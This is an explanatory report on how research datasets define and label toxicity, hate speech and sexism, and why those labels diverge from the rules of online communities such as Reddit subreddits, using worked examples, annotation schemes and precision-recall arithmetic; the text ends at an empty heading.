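# Research definitions of toxicity and the norms of online communities: where they differ and what that does to moderation models

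## What does a toxicity model decide, and what does a moderator decide?

Content moderation means deciding what people may post on an online service and what must be removed. On X, YouTube or Facebook, company staff and software do most of this work, using one set of categories for everybody. Reddit leaves much of it to its users. It consists of hundreds of thousands of topic-based communities called subreddits, whose names are written with an "r/" in front. Each subreddit has its own rules and its own moderators, mostly volunteers, who remove content that breaks the rules.

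A toxicity model is software that gives a piece of text a numerical score for how rude, disrespectful or otherwise harmful it is. The best known is Perspective API, a free service that Google's subsidiary Jigsaw launched in 2017. At its peak, it handled 500 million requests a day, according to *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026).

A toxicity model and a moderator decide different things, though it is easy to mistake the model for an inexpensive moderator who never tires. Communities have reasons to want such a moderator. Volunteers are often eager for tools that reduce their workload, as Kachwala, Truong and colleagues note in *PluRule* (2026). Discourse, which makes forum software, offers a module that scores every new post for toxicity and can automatically flag those with high scores. Perspective closes on 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement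 and Transition Period*, so its users have to decide what should replace it.

### From annotators to a flag

Suppose someone writes "You're ugly, and the haircut isn't helping" under a stranger's photo. The people who built the toxicity model have already decided most of what happens next.

*Ex Machina* (Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon, 2016) describes the whole process for one case, the Jigsaw and Wikimedia Foundation project that Perspective grew out of. The researchers wanted to find personal attacks on the talk pages of English Wikipedia, where editors discuss articles and each other's work. They asked paid online workers a question about each of 115,737 comments: "Does the comment contain a personal attack or harassment?" People who label examples this way are called annotators, and they usually come from outside the community whose posts they judge. At least ten of the project's 4,053 annotators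 judged each comment. All of them had passed a short test, and the researchers knew little else about them.

Researchers then have to combine the ten annotators' answers into one label. The simplest way is to take a majority vote. The other is to keep the proportion, so a comment that seven of ten annotators called an attack is labeled 0.7. Wulczyn and his co-authors tried both, and the models trained on proportions did better, even at predicting the majority vote.

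The model learns from these labels which features of a text go with a verdict of "attack". The features were short sequences of letters and words. The researchers left out the author's history and the surrounding discussion, partly so that others could use the model beyond Wikipedia. The model gives each new comment a score between 0 and 1. If the training labels were proportions, the score estimates the share of annotators who would call the comment an attack.

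The meaning of a toxicity score is not always clear. A GitHub user quoted a documentation example in which "You are an idiot" has a toxicity score of 0.8, explained as 8 in 10 people finding it toxic. But Hartmann and colleagues argue that Perspective's scores correspond to neither annotator agreement nor severity.

Someone still has to choose a threshold, the score above which the software flags a comment. Wulczyn and colleagues chose 0.425 because, at that threshold, the number of comments the model wrongly flagged equaled the number of attacks it missed. *Reading Between the Demographic Lines* (2020), which used comments from Civil Comments, a defunct news-commenting platform, set the threshold at 0.5. The reply to the question on GitHub suggested 0.7 as a starting point and added that the right value depends on how much one minds each kind of mistake. A comment that scores 0.6 would be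 flagged under the first two thresholds but not the third.

Measurement theory distinguishes the construct, the explicitly defined idea that a measurement is meant to capture, from its operationalisation, the steps that turn the construct into labels or scores. For Perspective, the construct is toxicity, which Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable comment that is likely to drive someone out of a discussion. The operationalisation includes the question put to annotators, the answers they can choose from, the method of combining those answers, and the threshold. In *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, for example, Goyal, Rosen and colleagues (2022) let annotators choose "very toxic", "toxic", "unsure" or "not toxic". Each part of the operationalisation could have been chosen differently without changing the definition.

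The haircut comment probably counts as toxic under any of them. Most annotators who saw the sentence without context would call it rude, so a model trained on their labels should give it a high score. It would get the same score on every site and under every photo, because the model receives only the text.

### From a norm to a removal

A moderator starts from the community's norms. *A Just and Comprehensive Strategy for Using NLP to Address Online Abuse* (Jurgens, Chandrasekharan and Hemphill, 2019) describes social norms as standards that the members of a group understand and that guide their behaviour without the force of law. A community norm is such a standard in one online community. According to *ValueScope* (2024), most of these norms stay implicit and show only in how members treat each other's posts. When moderators write a norm down, it becomes a community rule. Platform policy,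 the rules that a company applies across its whole service, takes precedence over both norms and community rules, so a subreddit must follow it whatever its members prefer.

Kachwala and colleagues use r/santamonica, a subreddit for the Californian city, as an example. Two of its seven rules, on respect for other users and on hateful speech, overlap with what a toxicity model measures. The others restrict posts to Santa Monica, limit spam and low-effort posts, explain how to appeal a ban, and forbid calling people paid shills merely for disagreeing.

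In December 2020, members there were arguing about a lawsuit against a hotel redevelopment. One had defended the hotel as good for local business and tax revenue. Another replied, "You must work for Dell," and went on to call Dell a tax avoider and "a right wing a-hole". A toxicity model might well flag this reply for its last few words, but the recorded violation was of the rule against calling people shills. To find it, a moderator had to know the rule, read the earlier comment, and recognise "You must work for Dell" as an accusation of taking money. Kachwala and colleagues describe the moderator's task as a multiple-choice question about which of the community's rules, if any, a comment breaks in its thread.

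Moderators' decisions are less uniform than a list of rules suggests. Moderation teams often write shared guidelines and revise them after difficult incidents (Koshy, Choi and colleagues, *Venire*, 2024), but the moderator who takes a case from the queue normally decides it alone. Some moderators start with almost no guidance; one interviewee was told, in effect, to do whatever seemed to make the community better. Koshy and colleagues know of only two studies that measured how often moderators disagree. In both, moderators judged old comments from a large discussion subreddit. Pairs of moderators disagreed on 13% of comments in one study and 23% in the other.

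Moderators also miss violations. Wulczyn and colleagues estimated that only 17.9% of personal attacks on Wikipedia led to a warning or a block within a week, although Wikipedia forbids them. A comment may still be up because a moderator approved it or because no moderator read it.

### The same insult in two subreddits

The haircut comment would break r/santamonica's rule about respecting other users, but it would be an ordinary contribution in r/RoastMe.

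r/RoastMe opened in 2015 as a place where people post photos of themselves and ask strangers to insult them. Dynel and Poppi (2019), in *Quid rides?*, set out how it works. The person in the photo must be an adult and must show a sign bearing the subreddit's name, which serves as consent. Commenters compete to be funny. "You have a face for podcasts" is one of the milder results. The rules prohibit "hating" and "bullying", and moderators watch over the exchanges. Another rule, "don't be evil", bars anything that could imply a wish for physical harm, as Inverse's *The strange psychology of Reddit's r/RoastMe* reports. So r/RoastMe does have limits on what people may say to each other, but an insult to someone's appearance falls well inside them.

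Most members of r/RoastMe seem to take the insults as play. Jung, Asati and colleagues, in *The Strange Case of Jekyll and Hyde*, studied people who were active both there and in r/ToastMe, a subreddit where strangers exchange compliments. These users wrote like the regulars of whichever subreddit they were in, which suggests that the harshness comes more from the place than from the person. Of 39 who answered a survey, 87% said they came to r/RoastMe for the wordplay and four said they came to humiliate others, but the respondents were a small, self-selected group of enthusiasts. In the 16 interviews Kasunic and Kaufman (2018) conducted for *At Least the Pizzas You Make Are Hot*, participants described norms that made them feel safer, yet some still worried about psychological harm, so an insult can hurt even where the community permits it.

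A toxicity model has no access to this context. In *Analyzing Toxicity in Deep Conversations*, Shankaran and Sharma (2024) ran a toxicity classifier over 152,008 comments from r/RoastMe and compared them with comments from seven subreddits that tolerate profanity but where nobody had asked for abuse. The scores followed similar patterns, with a correlation between a comment's toxicity and that of the conversation below it of 0.66 in r/RoastMe and an average of 0.63 in the others. But the classifier scored each comment's words without the photo or the sign, so the scores could not reflect consent. The results show that patterns in toxicity scores do little to separate invited insults from uninvited ones, but they don't establish Shankaran and Sharma's conclusion that the two kinds of community have the same toxicity norms. Discourse's instructions for its Perspective plugin similarly warn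 forum administrators that friendly swearing and insults easily cross the threshold on the standard model.

### The polite advertisement

Another comment might read, "Hi everyone! I've just opened a small pottery studio and would love your support. Link below, thanks for looking!" Annotators asked whether this is toxic would have no reason to say yes, so a model trained on their labels should give it a toxicity score close to zero. Most subreddits would still remove it as spam.

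As with the insult, the words alone don't determine whether a post is allowed. Kachwala and colleagues point out that self-promotion is required in communities that exist for showing off creative work. r/santamonica allows some self-promotion, letting local businesses post if they are offering members a special deal. But a polite question about neighbouring Venice would break its rules, which send Venice matters to r/LosAngeles.

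A toxicity model and a moderator can therefore disagree in two ways. A comment can be toxic but permitted, like the haircut insult in r/RoastMe, or forbidden but not toxic, like the pottery advertisement in nearly every community. Raising the model's threshold can reduce the first kind of disagreement. A forum of friends who swear a lot would get fewer needless flags, but the model would also miss some real abuse. Changing the threshold doesn't help with the second kind, because a threshold low enough to catch the advertisement would flag almost every comment on the site.

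Few communities seem to be unusually toxic. *Understanding Longitudinal Behaviors of Toxic Accounts on Reddit* (2022) examined 35,840 subreddits, each with a stable share of toxic comments, and only 5.1% of them had a higher share than Reddit as a whole. This share is only a rough guide to what a community permits, since a high share can also mean that the moderators are overwhelmed or absent.

### Counting the errors

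Researchers describe a model's mistakes with a few standard figures. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 comments, moderators removed 50. A model flags 40, including 20 of the 50 that moderators removed.

Precision is the share of flagged items that are true violations, here 20 out of 40, or 0.50. Recall is the share of true violations that the model flags, here 20 out of 50, or 0.40. F1 combines the two as their harmonic mean, which stays close to the lower figure when they are far apart:

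F1 = 2 × (0.50 × 0.40) / (0.50 + 0.40) ≈ 0.44

Accuracy would make this model look better than it is. It handled 950 of the 1,000 comments correctly, or 95%, but a model that never flagged anything would score the same. Some studies report macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for each class. This model's F1 is about 0.97 for the comments that moderators left alone, which raises its macro F1 to about 0.71, much higher than its F1 for the comments they removed.

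Wulczyn and colleagues built a model with a precision and a recall of 0.63 at its chosen threshold. About 0.9% of randomly chosen Wikipedia comments were attacks, so 10,000 comments would contain about 90. The model would flag about 90 comments, of which about 57 would be attacks, and it would miss the other 33 attacks.

In these definitions, a "true violation" is any comment that the reference labels mark as a violation. Wulczyn and colleagues used annotators' labels, and acknowledged that the Wikipedia community might understand a personal attack differently. In the imaginary case, the labels came from the moderators. Suppose the model's 20 wrong flags were all friendly insults, and the 30 removals it missed were all advertisements and off-topic posts. Outside annotators who judged the same 1,000 comments for toxicity could then mark as toxic exactly the 40 comments that the model flagged.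 Against their labels, the model's precision, recall and F1 would all be 1.

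## How do researchers define toxicity and hate speech, and how does a definition become a label?

A model's measured performance depends on the labels it has to match. To produce those labels, researchers choose a definition, a way of finding texts, a group of annotators, and a method of combining the annotators' answers into one. The best-known datasets differ in these choices.

### The datasets of 2016 to 2019

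In *Hateful Symbols or Hateful People?*, Waseem and Hovy (2016) drew on critical race theory to write a checklist for identifying racist and sexist tweets. A tweet counted if it met any one item, such as using a racial or sexist slur, negatively stereotyping a minority, or defending xenophobia.

In *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*, Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017) thought that earlier work, including Waseem and Hovy's, had failed to distinguish hate speech from offensive language. They defined hate speech as language that expresses hatred towards a group, or that aims to demean, humiliate or insult its members. They put offensive language in a separate category, meant for cases like people quoting rap lyrics or teenagers using slurs while playing video games.

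The Wikipedia project's researchers studied a still narrower category, personal attacks. Jigsaw then broadened the question to toxicity and had about 5,000 crowd workers rate some 160,000 Wikipedia comments. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) describes Jigsaw's much larger follow-up set, which came from Civil Comments.

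By 2018 the field had many overlapping labels. Founta, Djouvas and colleagues (2018), in *Large Scale Crowdsourcing and Characterization of Twitter Abusive Behavior*, complained that researchers chose among "offensive", "abusive", "aggressive" and other labels without explaining why, and they ran experiments to find which ones annotators could tell apart. In 2019, 115 teams submitted results to OffensEval, a public contest in detecting offensive tweets (Zampieri, Malmasi and colleagues, 2019, *SemEval-2019 Task 6*). *SemEval-2020 Task 12* (2020), the report on the next year's contest, restates the definition, under which a tweet is offensive if it contains inappropriate language, insults or threats, and a tweet with any profanity can't count as inoffensive.

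| Dataset | What counts | Texts | Annotators | How votes became a label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy | Racism or sexism, by checklist | 16,914 tweets, found through hate-related terms and users | The researchers, with one outside reviewer | The researchers' label, after review |
| Davidson and colleagues | Hate speech, offensive language, or neither | 24,802 tweets containing terms from a hate-speech word list | Three or more crowd workers per tweet | Majority; tweets without one dropped out |
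| Wulczyn and colleagues | Personal attack or harassment | 115,737 Wikipedia comments, a third of them random | At least ten crowd workers per comment | Majority, or share of votes |
| Borkan and colleagues | Toxicity | 1.8 million comments from news sites | Up to ten crowd workers for most comments | Share of votes, usually cut at 0.5 |
| Founta and colleagues | Abusive, hateful, spam or normal | 80,000 tweets, seven-eighths of them random | Five crowd workers per tweet | The label with the most votes |
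| Zampieri and colleagues | Insults, threats, profanity | Over 14,000 tweets from keyword searches | Two crowd workers, and a third if they disagreed | Majority |

The sentence "That printer is a piece of shit" is offensive under the OffensEval definition because it is profane. It also fits the definition of abusive language that Founta and colleagues showed their annotators, which covers profanity that debases "someone or something". It is not a personal attack, and it matches no item on Waseem and Hovy's checklist.

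An annotator could reasonably call the sentence "I have nothing against Catholics, but nobody should let them teach" hateful under the definition used by Founta and her co-authors, which names religion among the grounds for hate speech. The sentence is harder to classify under the OffensEval definition because it contains no profanity, threat or obvious insult. So these datasets can't be ordered from mild to severe, with each stricter definition keeping only the worst of what a looser one catches.

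### Can annotators tell the categories apart?

Founta and colleagues began with seven labels: offensive, abusive, hateful, aggressive, cyberbullying, spam and normal. Annotators had to confirm that they had read a definition of each. In a trial on 300 tweets with five judgments apiece, agreement was high, mostly because many of the tweets were plainly normal or spam. The researchers then took the 88 tweets that annotators had marked as inappropriate and collected at least ten judgments on each, usually about twenty. Agreement fell sharply, because annotators could not agree on which kind of inappropriate content a tweet contained.

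The researchers first dropped the "cyberbullying" label because hardly any annotators chose it and because its definition normally involves repeated behaviour, which a single tweet can't show. They then merged "offensive", "abusive" and "aggressive" because the three overlapped so much. They tried each word as the name of the merged category, got similar results, and settled on "abusive". They kept "hateful" separate because its votes did not follow those of any other label and its definition named particular target groups.

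With four labels left, at least four of five annotators agreed on almost 70% of the trial tweets. The researchers acknowledge that agreement rose partly because choosing among four options is easier than choosing among seven. But the result also suggests that many of the field's terms mark distinctions that ordinary readers don't make, even with the definitions in front of them.

### Finding enough abuse to label

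Abuse is rare in ordinary text. Founta and colleagues put it at between 0.1% and 3% of tweets, depending on the label. At 1%, paying to label 10,000 random tweets would yield about 100 abusive ones, so nearly all researchers have looked for ways to raise the share of abuse in their samples.

Researchers usually find posts to label by searching for keywords. Davidson and colleagues searched Twitter for terms that internet users had reported to the website Hatebase as hate speech. The search led to 33,458 users, whose timelines held 85.4 million tweets. From these, the researchers drew a random sample of 25,000 tweets that contained at least one of the terms. Annotators labeled only 5% of the sample as hate speech by majority vote, so the terms were a poor guide. They included words such as "charlie" and "bird", which hardly anybody uses hatefully.

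Keyword sampling also limits what a model can learn. A tweet that denies some group the right to live in the country, but uses no word on the list, cannot enter the dataset. When the model that Davidson and his co-authors trained mistook hateful tweets for harmless ones, those tweets tended to contain no slurs or curses, and the researchers concluded that the field needed training data gathered by other means. Searching by user has a different drawback. Nine people wrote all the racist tweets in Waseem and Hovy's set, nearly 2,000 of them, so a model trained on it may partly be learning those people's favourite topics.

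Other teams mixed random texts with texts selected as more likely to be abusive. Founta and colleagues collected 32 million tweets over eleven days in 2017 and chose one-eighth of their final set from tweets that had a strongly negative tone and at least one offensive word. Abusive and hateful labels made up about 4% of the judgments on random tweets and nearly half of the judgments on the chosen tweets. Wulczyn and colleagues supplemented random Wikipedia comments with comments that users had written around the time the site blocked them for personal attacks. Of these added comments, 16.9% were attacks, compared with 0.9% of the random ones.

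The mixture matters a great deal for precision. Suppose a model catches 80% of attacks and wrongly flags 5% of harmless comments, wherever they come from. Among the comments from blocked users its precision would be

(0.80 × 0.169) / (0.80 × 0.169 + 0.05 × 0.831) ≈ 0.76

Among random comments, the same model would have a precision of

(0.80 × 0.009) / (0.80 × 0.009 + 0.05 × 0.991) ≈ 0.13

About three in four flags would be right in one case and one in eight in the other, even though the model and the definition are the same. A forum that chooses its software by the higher figure will get more wrong flags than it expects.

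The Civil Comments set largely avoids this problem because it is the archive of a whole platform. Borkan and colleagues report that 8% of its comments are toxic. The set is limited to comments posted on English-language news sites between 2015 and 2017.

### Merging the votes

The rule for combining annotators' answers can change the size of a category severalfold. Of the tweets that Davidson and colleagues collected, 5% were hate speech by majority vote and 1.3% by unanimous vote. Requiring unanimity would have left them about a quarter as much hate speech to train on, though the examples would presumably have been clearer.

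When annotators choose among more than two labels, a text can receive a label that most of them did not choose. Founta and colleagues report that at least four of the five annotators agreed on 55.9% of their 80,000 tweets, but that 7.5%, or about 6,000 tweets, got their label from only two votes.

Using the share of votes as the label preserves more information, but it still treats some different answers as the same. Annotators for Civil Comments could answer "very toxic", "toxic", "hard to say" or "not toxic". According to the competition description copied in *Conversations Toxicity Detection*, the label is the share who chose either of the toxic options, and a comment counts as toxic from 0.5 upwards. If four people choose "toxic", three "hard to say" and three "not toxic", the label is 0.4 and the comment counts as not toxic, although most of the people who gave a definite answer called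 it toxic. "Very toxic" and "toxic" also weigh the same, so a comment that all ten people call "toxic" gets a label of 1.0, while one that six call "very toxic" and four "hard to say" gets 0.6.

Later users often discard the shares anyway. *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (2023), for example, converted the shares for 448,000 of these comments into a yes or no by majority. A six-to-four split among annotators and a unanimous vote can then produce the same label.

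### How "and" became "or"

Jigsaw's definition of toxicity, as Goyal and colleagues give it, has two conditions, and a comment must meet both. It must be rude, disrespectful or unreasonable, and it must be one "that is likely to make people leave a discussion".

Hartmann and colleagues point out that under the annotation scheme, a comment had to meet only one of the two conditions to count as toxic. Jigsaw's instructions to crowd workers described a toxic comment as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable "or otherwise somewhat likely to make a user leave a discussion". Some of Jigsaw's public texts also use the looser wording. For example, the competition announcement copied in *toxic comments classification* calls comments toxic if they are rude, disrespectful "or otherwise likely" to make someone leave.

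In a hypothetical example, a beginner on a cycling forum asks how to get a pedal off and receives the reply, "What a stupid question. You need a 15 mm spanner, and the left one unscrews clockwise." Ten annotators read the reply, and eight find it rude. Three of those eight also think it would drive the beginner away, while the other seven annotators expect the beginner to say thanks and find a spanner.

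If both conditions must hold, three annotators out of ten should answer "toxic". The label is 0.3, and the comment counts as not toxic. If either is enough, eight should answer "toxic", the label is 0.8, and the comment becomes an example from which a model learns what toxicity looks like. In general, the difference between the two labels is

(share who find it rude) + (share who expect people to leave) − 2 × (share who think both)

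which here is 0.8 + 0.3 − 0.6 = 0.5. The difference can't be negative, so moving from "and" to "or" can only raise a label.

The comments it raises most are rude ones that nobody minds, such as swearing among friends, blunt but helpful answers, and the insults people request on r/RoastMe. Communities are also most likely to permit these comments. Some of the gap between toxicity models and community norms may therefore come from the annotation scheme rather than from Jigsaw's idea of toxicity, which did include how people would react.

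The looser wording, under which a comment is toxic if it is rude "or" likely to make someone leave, has an advantage. If a stranger writes, "I see you've moved. Lovely house, and so close to your daughter's school," an annotator may find nothing rude in the words and still be sure that the recipient will leave. The comment is easy to count as toxic under this wording, but hard to if the definition says "and". Read literally, though, "or" would also cover a long post about tram timetables that bores people into leaving. Annotators presumably don't label such posts toxic, because they know what people usually mean by the word. If so, the labels depend partly on the annotators' own sense of "toxic" and only partly on the definition.

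It is unclear how much the wording changed Jigsaw's data. Annotators gave one toxicity rating, not one for each condition, so the released labels don't show how many comments qualified on rudeness alone. There is some reason to think the number is large. Hartmann and colleagues cite two findings that fit poorly with the idea that rude comments generally drive people out. In an experiment, removing toxic posts from people's feeds reduced the time they spent on social media, and in a study of Twitter, toxic conversations grew larger than others. However, time on a platform is not the same as staying in a discussion.

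The wording also changed between datasets. In the Civil Comments description copied in *Conversations Toxicity Detection*, a toxic comment is again one "that is somewhat likely to make you leave a discussion", so both conditions apply. The criticism therefore holds for labels made under the "or otherwise" instructions, but less clearly for this set. The question is also about whether "you" would leave, while the definition is about whether people would. A thick-skinned annotator might answer the two differently.

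### Applying a definition or giving an opinion

In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2022) distinguish prescriptive from descriptive annotation. In prescriptive annotation, researchers give annotators a definition to apply regardless of their own views, while in descriptive annotation they ask for those views. Waseem and Hovy's checklist is prescriptive. Kumar, Kelley and colleagues took the descriptive approach in *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, surveying 17,280 people about what they personally considered toxic.

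When annotators apply a definition, two different answers to the same comment mean that one of them made a mistake or that the definition is incomplete. Researchers can correct the mistake or revise the definition, and a majority vote is a sensible way to filter out slips. But if annotators are giving their opinions, both answers may be accurate reports of what they think, and a majority vote discards one.

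A company with a written policy needs prescriptive labels, because it wants a model that applies the policy the same way every time. Someone who wants to know how many readers a comment would offend, or which readers, needs descriptive labels. Röttger and his co-authors argue that dataset builders should choose one approach and say which they chose. Many have done neither, so their labels mix annotators' readings of the definition with their personal opinions, and the two can't be separated. Jigsaw, for example, gives annotators a definition and then asks about their own likely reaction.

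A short definition may not be enough to make annotation prescriptive. Röttger and his co-authors had different groups of annotators label the same tweets for hate speech. Annotators with detailed guidelines agreed much more often, while a brief definition helped little if at all. Davidson and colleagues' findings fit this. Their annotators had the definition, a paragraph explaining it, and a warning that an offensive word does not by itself make a tweet hateful. They still tended to call racist and homophobic slurs hate speech and sexist ones merely offensive. The definition does not distinguish between these kinds of slurs, so the distinction came from the annotators, and the majority vote made it part of the labels treated as correct.

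### Moving a model to another dataset

Researchers don't use "toxic", "abusive" and "hateful" consistently, so a model trained on one dataset may not do well on another. Fortuna, Soler-Company and Wanner (2020), in *Toxic, Hateful, Offensive or Abusive?*, compared the categories of several public datasets and concluded that most were incompatible. Researchers had used different names for equivalent content and the same name for different content. Berezin, Farahbakhsh and Crespi, in *Toxicity Is a Property of Communicative Events*, add that two datasets can label the same sentence "toxic" and "non-toxic" without either being inconsistent, because each follows its own definition.

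In a follow-up, *How Well Do Hate Speech, Toxicity, Abusive and Offensive Language Classification Models Generalize Across Datasets?* (2021), the same three researchers converted the labels of nine English datasets to a common scheme, trained four kinds of model on them, and tested each model on its own dataset and on the others. Models trained on broad categories such as "toxic", "abusive" or "offensive" transferred better than models trained on "hate speech". Models performed well on other datasets only if they performed well on their own, but good performance on their own did not guarantee good transfer. Transfer also depended on how many of the words in the new dataset the model had never seen.

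Some of the loss in measured performance comes from differences in definition alone, and improving the model cannot remove it. In the tweet dataset of Davidson and colleagues, 5% of tweets are labelled hate speech and 76% offensive but not hateful. A detector that flagged exactly this 81% would make no mistakes under a definition that covers all offensive language, but against the hate speech labels it would have a recall of 1 and a precision of 5/81, or about 0.06. The effect can be nearly as large in real cases. Hartmann and colleagues cite a test of Perspective against human judgments of political incivility in tweets by members of the US Congress, in which F1 never rose above 0.33 at any threshold.

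The choice of definition still matters when large language models, which can be given a definition in the prompt, classify text. In *Untangling Hate Speech Definitions*, Korre, Muti and colleagues (2025) collected 493 definitions of hate speech from dictionaries, research papers, Wikipedia, laws and platform policies, and broke each into its components. The definitions varied widely, even though their writers often borrowed from one another. When the researchers put different definitions into the prompts of three openly available models, the models' classifications changed.

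### Why keep to one definition?

A fixed definition can still be a good idea, and Davidson and colleagues had a good reason for wanting a narrow one. Hate speech is a crime in many countries and a serious accusation everywhere, so a category that includes rap lyrics wrongly labels many people as hateful. Separating hate speech from merely offensive language helped, and their model classified only about 5% of the offensive tweets as hate speech. But the clearer definition came with a harder task, and the model was much less good at identifying hate speech, with a precision of 0.44 and a recall of 0.61.

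A stable definition also lets researchers compare results. The 115 teams in OffensEval could rank their systems because they all used the same labels. Hartmann and colleagues, who are severe critics of Perspective, acknowledge that its wide adoption made studies comparable. If every team wrote its own definition, nobody could tell whether a new model was better than last year's or just had an easier definition to match. A community that knows exactly what a model's labels mean can at least work out which of its own rules the model doesn't cover.

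Choosing a question because annotators answer it consistently can produce labels that don't measure what the dataset was meant to measure. Wulczyn and colleagues tried several phrasings of their question on 1,000 comments and kept the one on which annotators agreed most. This is a reasonable way to choose, but it favours the phrasing that outsiders find easiest to answer, which may not be the one closest to Wikipedia's policy. Agreement in the final data was still only moderate, at 0.45 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Annotators could also mark a comment as reporting or quoting an attack, but the study did not use that distinction, so a comment that repeated an insult to complain about it could end up in the same class as the original insult.

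### What newer datasets do differently

Some recent datasets publish every annotator's answer instead of a single merged label, and sometimes include the exact words that prompted each answer. Users can then choose how to merge the answers, or whether to merge them at all. Goyal and colleagues did this early, releasing all 382,500 individual annotations for their 25,500 comments. Each comment had fifteen ratings from three groups of annotators, and releasing the ratings separately let others study where the groups differed.

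For some datasets from 2025, researchers asked experienced moderators whether a comment needed moderation and why, instead of asking crowd workers whether it was toxic. In *PluRule*, Kachwala and colleagues take the label from a moderator's recorded decision, along with the thread and the community's rules. The label then measures whether a comment broke a particular rule in a particular community, rather than whether it was toxic.

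Berezin and colleagues propose redefining toxicity as a property of an event in which some audience perceives a message as breaking the relevant norms and feels stress as a result. Both conditions must hold, as in Jigsaw's original wording. A vicious message in Chinese to somebody who can't read Chinese would score low, and a joke meant kindly could score high. They say existing toxicity models estimate only the perceived norm violation, and only for an assumed or average context. Their proposed measurement would be hard to carry out, since annotators would need to know who read a comment and how those readers took it.

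The definition can also come from outside the dataset. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, two openly available models for screening text, take a written policy as part of their input, so a user can change what counts as a violation without collecting new labels. Hartmann and colleagues see this as progress in handling context, but they note that it lets whoever writes the prompt choose the definition, and that people track versions of their prompts no more carefully than Jigsaw tracked versions of its models.

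## How is sexism defined in datasets, and why do the definitions disagree?

Sexism can be harder to recognise from its wording than most of what toxicity models flag. "Women are delicate flowers who need to be cherished" is polite and affectionate, yet one major dataset includes it as an example of sexism. It would probably fall outside the definitions used for other datasets. Researchers have defined sexism as a kind of hate speech, as hatred of women, as a set of attitudes that psychologists measure, and as a list of categories that explain why a post is objectionable. They disagree most about friendly-sounding remarks and posts that describe or criticise someone else's sexism.

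### Hate speech, misogyny and compliments

Waseem and Hovy divided hate speech into two classes, sexism and racism. "Women can't read maps" would count as sexism under their checklist because it is a negative stereotype, but the line about delicate flowers doesn't clearly match any item. Even people who knew the criteria found sexism hard to judge. It accounted for 85% of the disagreements between annotators, according to Guest, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) in *An Expert Annotated Dataset for the Detection of Online Misogyny*.

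Other researchers labeled misogyny (roughly, hatred of women). Anzovino, Fersini and Rosso sorted misogynistic tweets into five types, and their work led to the 2018 Automatic Misogyny Identification (AMI) contest, the first in a series. Guest and colleagues report that competing systems could separate misogynistic tweets from others with high accuracy but were worse at telling the types apart.

Guest and colleagues built a dataset from Reddit threads in 34 subreddits with some connection to misogyny and 71 random ones. Trained annotators read each comment in its thread. To count as misogynistic, a comment had to direct abuse at women or at a closely related group such as feminists. The annotators' first judgments agreed only moderately, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.49, so they met weekly to discuss their disagreements until they reached a consensus.

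Datasets don't use the words "misogyny" and "sexism" consistently, although "misogyny" sounds narrower. *Annotating Online Misogyny* (Zeinert, Inie and Derczynski, 2021) formally defines misogyny as a type of hate speech. But according to *SemEval-2023 Task 10* (Kirk, Yin and colleagues, 2023), the 2021 paper's account of misogyny is, in practice, close to a fairly broad account of sexism.

The psychologists Glick and Fiske argued in 1996 that sexism can be benevolent as well as hostile. Hostile sexism includes the belief that women demand special favours and call it equality. Benevolent sexism, such as the belief that women are pure and need men's protection, seems flattering but still treats women as less capable. In 2017, Jha and Mamidi added examples of benevolent sexism to Waseem and Hovy's data by searching Twitter for phrases like "smart for a girl". The combined set had 712 benevolent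 tweets, 2,254 hostile ones and 7,129 that were not sexist. These counts depend on what the researchers searched for, so they are weak evidence of how common each kind is.

### Categories that explain a label

Kirk and colleagues wanted models to explain why they call a post sexist, because users find it hard to challenge an unexplained decision. For their dataset and contest, Explainable Detection of Online Sexism (EDOS), they define sexist content as explicit or implicit abuse directed at women because of their gender, alone or combined with another identity, as with abuse of Muslim women. They divide this content into four categories and 11 narrower types.

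These are the categories used in AMI, in the dataset by Guest and her co-authors, and in EDOS. The AMI examples and the example of a threat are invented, and the other examples are the researchers' own.

| Scheme | Category | Mild example |
|---|---|---|
| AMI | Stereotype and objectification | "Women can't park." |
| AMI | Dominance | "A husband should have the final say." |
| AMI | Derailing | "Men get harassed too," in reply to a woman's complaint |
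| AMI | Sexual harassment and threats of violence | "Send me a photo in that dress," to a stranger |
| AMI | Discredit | "Silly cow." |
| Guest and colleagues | Misogynistic pejoratives | "Stacy", incel slang for an attractive, unattainable woman |
| Guest and colleagues | Misogynistic treatment | "I would never let my girlfriend do that" |
| Guest and colleagues | Misogynistic derogation | "Girls love your money more than you" |
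| Guest and colleagues | Gendered personal attacks | "That chick is dumb" |
| Kirk and colleagues | Threats, plans to harm and incitement | "Somebody should follow her home and give her a scare." |
| Kirk and colleagues | Derogation | "Women's football is so shit, they're so slow and clumsy" |
| Kirk and colleagues | Animosity | "Women are delicate flowers who need to be cherished" |
| Kirk and colleagues | Prejudiced discussion | "The leadership of men in boardrooms is a necessary evil" |

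Similar comments can get different labels. Guest and her co-authors count "That chick is dumb" as misogynistic. But when Kirk and colleagues checked EDOS for mistakes, they decided annotators were wrong to label "This woman is just stupid" sexist, because it insults one woman without attacking her gender. The word "chick" may explain the difference, though many moderators would probably treat the two comments alike.

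EDOS contains 20,000 comments, half from Gab, a social network that presents itself as a defender of free speech, including far-right speech. The other half came from 24 subreddits connected with the "manosphere", a loose group of online communities, many hostile to feminism or women. Three trained annotators, all women, read each comment, and experts settled disagreements. About 24% of the comments were labeled sexist.

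Kirk and her co-authors had first tried crowd workers on 200 comments that already had reference labels. By majority vote, the crowd labeled 96% of the sexist comments correctly but only 4% of the non-sexist ones, so it called almost everything sexist. The trained annotators labeled 96% of all the comments correctly. The researchers took this as a reason to pay for expertise, which seems fair, but it also means that the EDOS labels reflect a definition that people have to learn.

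A different system won each of the contest's three tasks. The winning macro F1 scores were 0.87 for separating sexist comments from the rest, 0.73 for choosing among the four categories, and 0.56 for choosing among the 11 types. The ten best systems at the first task all got the same 162 of the 4,000 test comments wrong. Most of these were sexist comments that the systems missed, most often in the animosity category. One was a joke about a smart car that won't start when the wife is in the driver's seat.

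### Testing the datasets against psychology

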